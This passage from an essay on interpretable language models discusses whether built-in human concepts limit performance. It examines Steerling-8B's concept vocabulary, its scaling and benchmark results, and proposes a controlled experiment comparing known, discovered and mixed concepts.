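Even if a purely human vocabulary were desirable, someone would have to decide whose vocabulary to use. Hewitt and colleagues show how cumbersome it is to express a concept in a language that has no word for it. Their examples are the Dutch "gezelligheid", which combines cosiness with warmth and sometimes friendship in company, and the Korean "jeong", an affection that develops only over time and can include hate as well as love. These examples also complicate matching, because a feature that tracked jeong exactly would match a concept that has a name in Korean, but an English-speaking auditor might see a muddle of affection, loyalty and resentment.

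Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations a person already has, and on what the person wants to do with it. They reject the idea that we can understand a network entirely in its own terms, because even methods that don't use labels, such as sparse autoencoders, involve human assumptions. They recommend more research on what makes explanations accessible to different kinds of people.

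Steerling-8B's list of concepts already reflects such choices. Somebody had to choose, for example, which demographic groups to include in its labels. An auditor looking for discrimination by caste would need different labels from one looking for discrimination by race.

Similarity judgements have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose everyone in one country picks the first of three images as the odd one out, and everyone in another picks the second. A network trained on both groups would learn to give each of those two images a probability of 50%, which matches the average but neither group. It would look as if people were unsure, when in fact everyone was certain.

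One partial solution is to give a feature several descriptions, each for a different language or profession. This works when groups use different words for the same concept, but not when they draw the concept's boundary in different places. The developer then has to choose one boundary or train a separate feature for each.

### Steerling-8B's scaling results

If human concepts limit a model, they should make it perform worse, and the effect might grow as models become more capable. Madsen and colleagues tested this while developing Steerling. For each of several computing budgets spanning a thousandfold range, they trained models of different sizes to find the best one. They did this with and without concepts, both for conventional language models and for models that fill in hidden tokens as Steerling does.

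Madsen and colleagues report that adding concepts imposed a small penalty that was fixed for each type of model and did not grow with scale. The concept module also takes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. It accounts for 4% at Steerling's size, and they calculate that it would fall below 1% in the largest models.

This is evidence against a steadily growing penalty. But the offset is in the scaling exponents, which describe how the best model size and amount of training data grow with computing power, so a fixed offset doesn't mean a fixed loss of ability. If concepts changed the exponent for model size by 0.02, for example, the best size would change by about 15% over a thousandfold increase in computing power, and by more beyond that. Comparing the prediction loss of models trained with and without concepts, using the same computing power, would measure the penalty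 most directly.

The extrapolation to Steerling is also imprecise. Madsen and colleagues used smaller models to predict its loss to within 0.11 nats. An error of that size means the predicted probability of the correct token is off by about 10% on average. Small reductions in loss can take a lot of computing power, so a meaningful penalty could fall within this margin.

### Comparison with other models

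On standard benchmarks, Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, and then another 150 billion in the second stage. Using 2 to 16 times as much computing power on a model of the same size and design would mean training it on roughly 2.7 to 22 trillion tokens.

A model with built-in concepts can therefore be useful, which many people doubted. But the comparison doesn't show how much the concepts lower performance, because the other models also had different training data and usually a different design. Steerling may have scored lower only because it had less computing power. Or good data, or something else, may have raised its score above what its computing power would predict, and the concepts may have cancelled part of that gain. Training a version of Steerling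 without concepts, on the same data and with the same computing power, would separate these possibilities.

### Why this is a weak test of a human vocabulary

Steerling isn't restricted to human concepts. Anything useful that the list of human concepts leaves out can still reach the output through the discovered concepts or the residual, and the layers before the concept module have no labels.

Guide Labs deliberately left the model free to use concepts other than human ones because, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed set of human concepts can't capture everything in the input. The scaling results therefore show that adding human concepts to a model with this freedom hurts its performance little. They don't test the critics' prediction, which was about a model restricted to human concepts.

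The closest test of their prediction is the smaller model that Guide Labs trained without a residual, which was clearly worse at predicting text. This supports the critics to some extent, since the listed concepts didn't capture everything the model needed. But the model also had discovered concepts, so its vocabulary wasn't purely human. Its worse performance may also have little to do with human concepts, because any limited set of directions, named or not, can discard information that a full activation would keep.

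Results from vision models don't settle whether matching human concepts makes a network perform worse. Fitting networks to human similarity judgements usually improved them in AligNet, but the human-aligned version of DINOv2 lost seven percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. Neither method restricted a network to a list of human concepts.

A proper test would train three versions of the same model, all without a residual and with the same data, computing power and number of concepts active at each token. One would use only known concepts, one only discovered concepts, and one a mixture. If the version with only discovered concepts did as badly as the version with only known ones, the bottleneck itself would be the cause. If it did much better, the difference would be the performance lost by restricting the model to that particular human vocabulary. Repeating the comparison at several model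 sizes would show whether that difference grows as models learn more that people have no words for.
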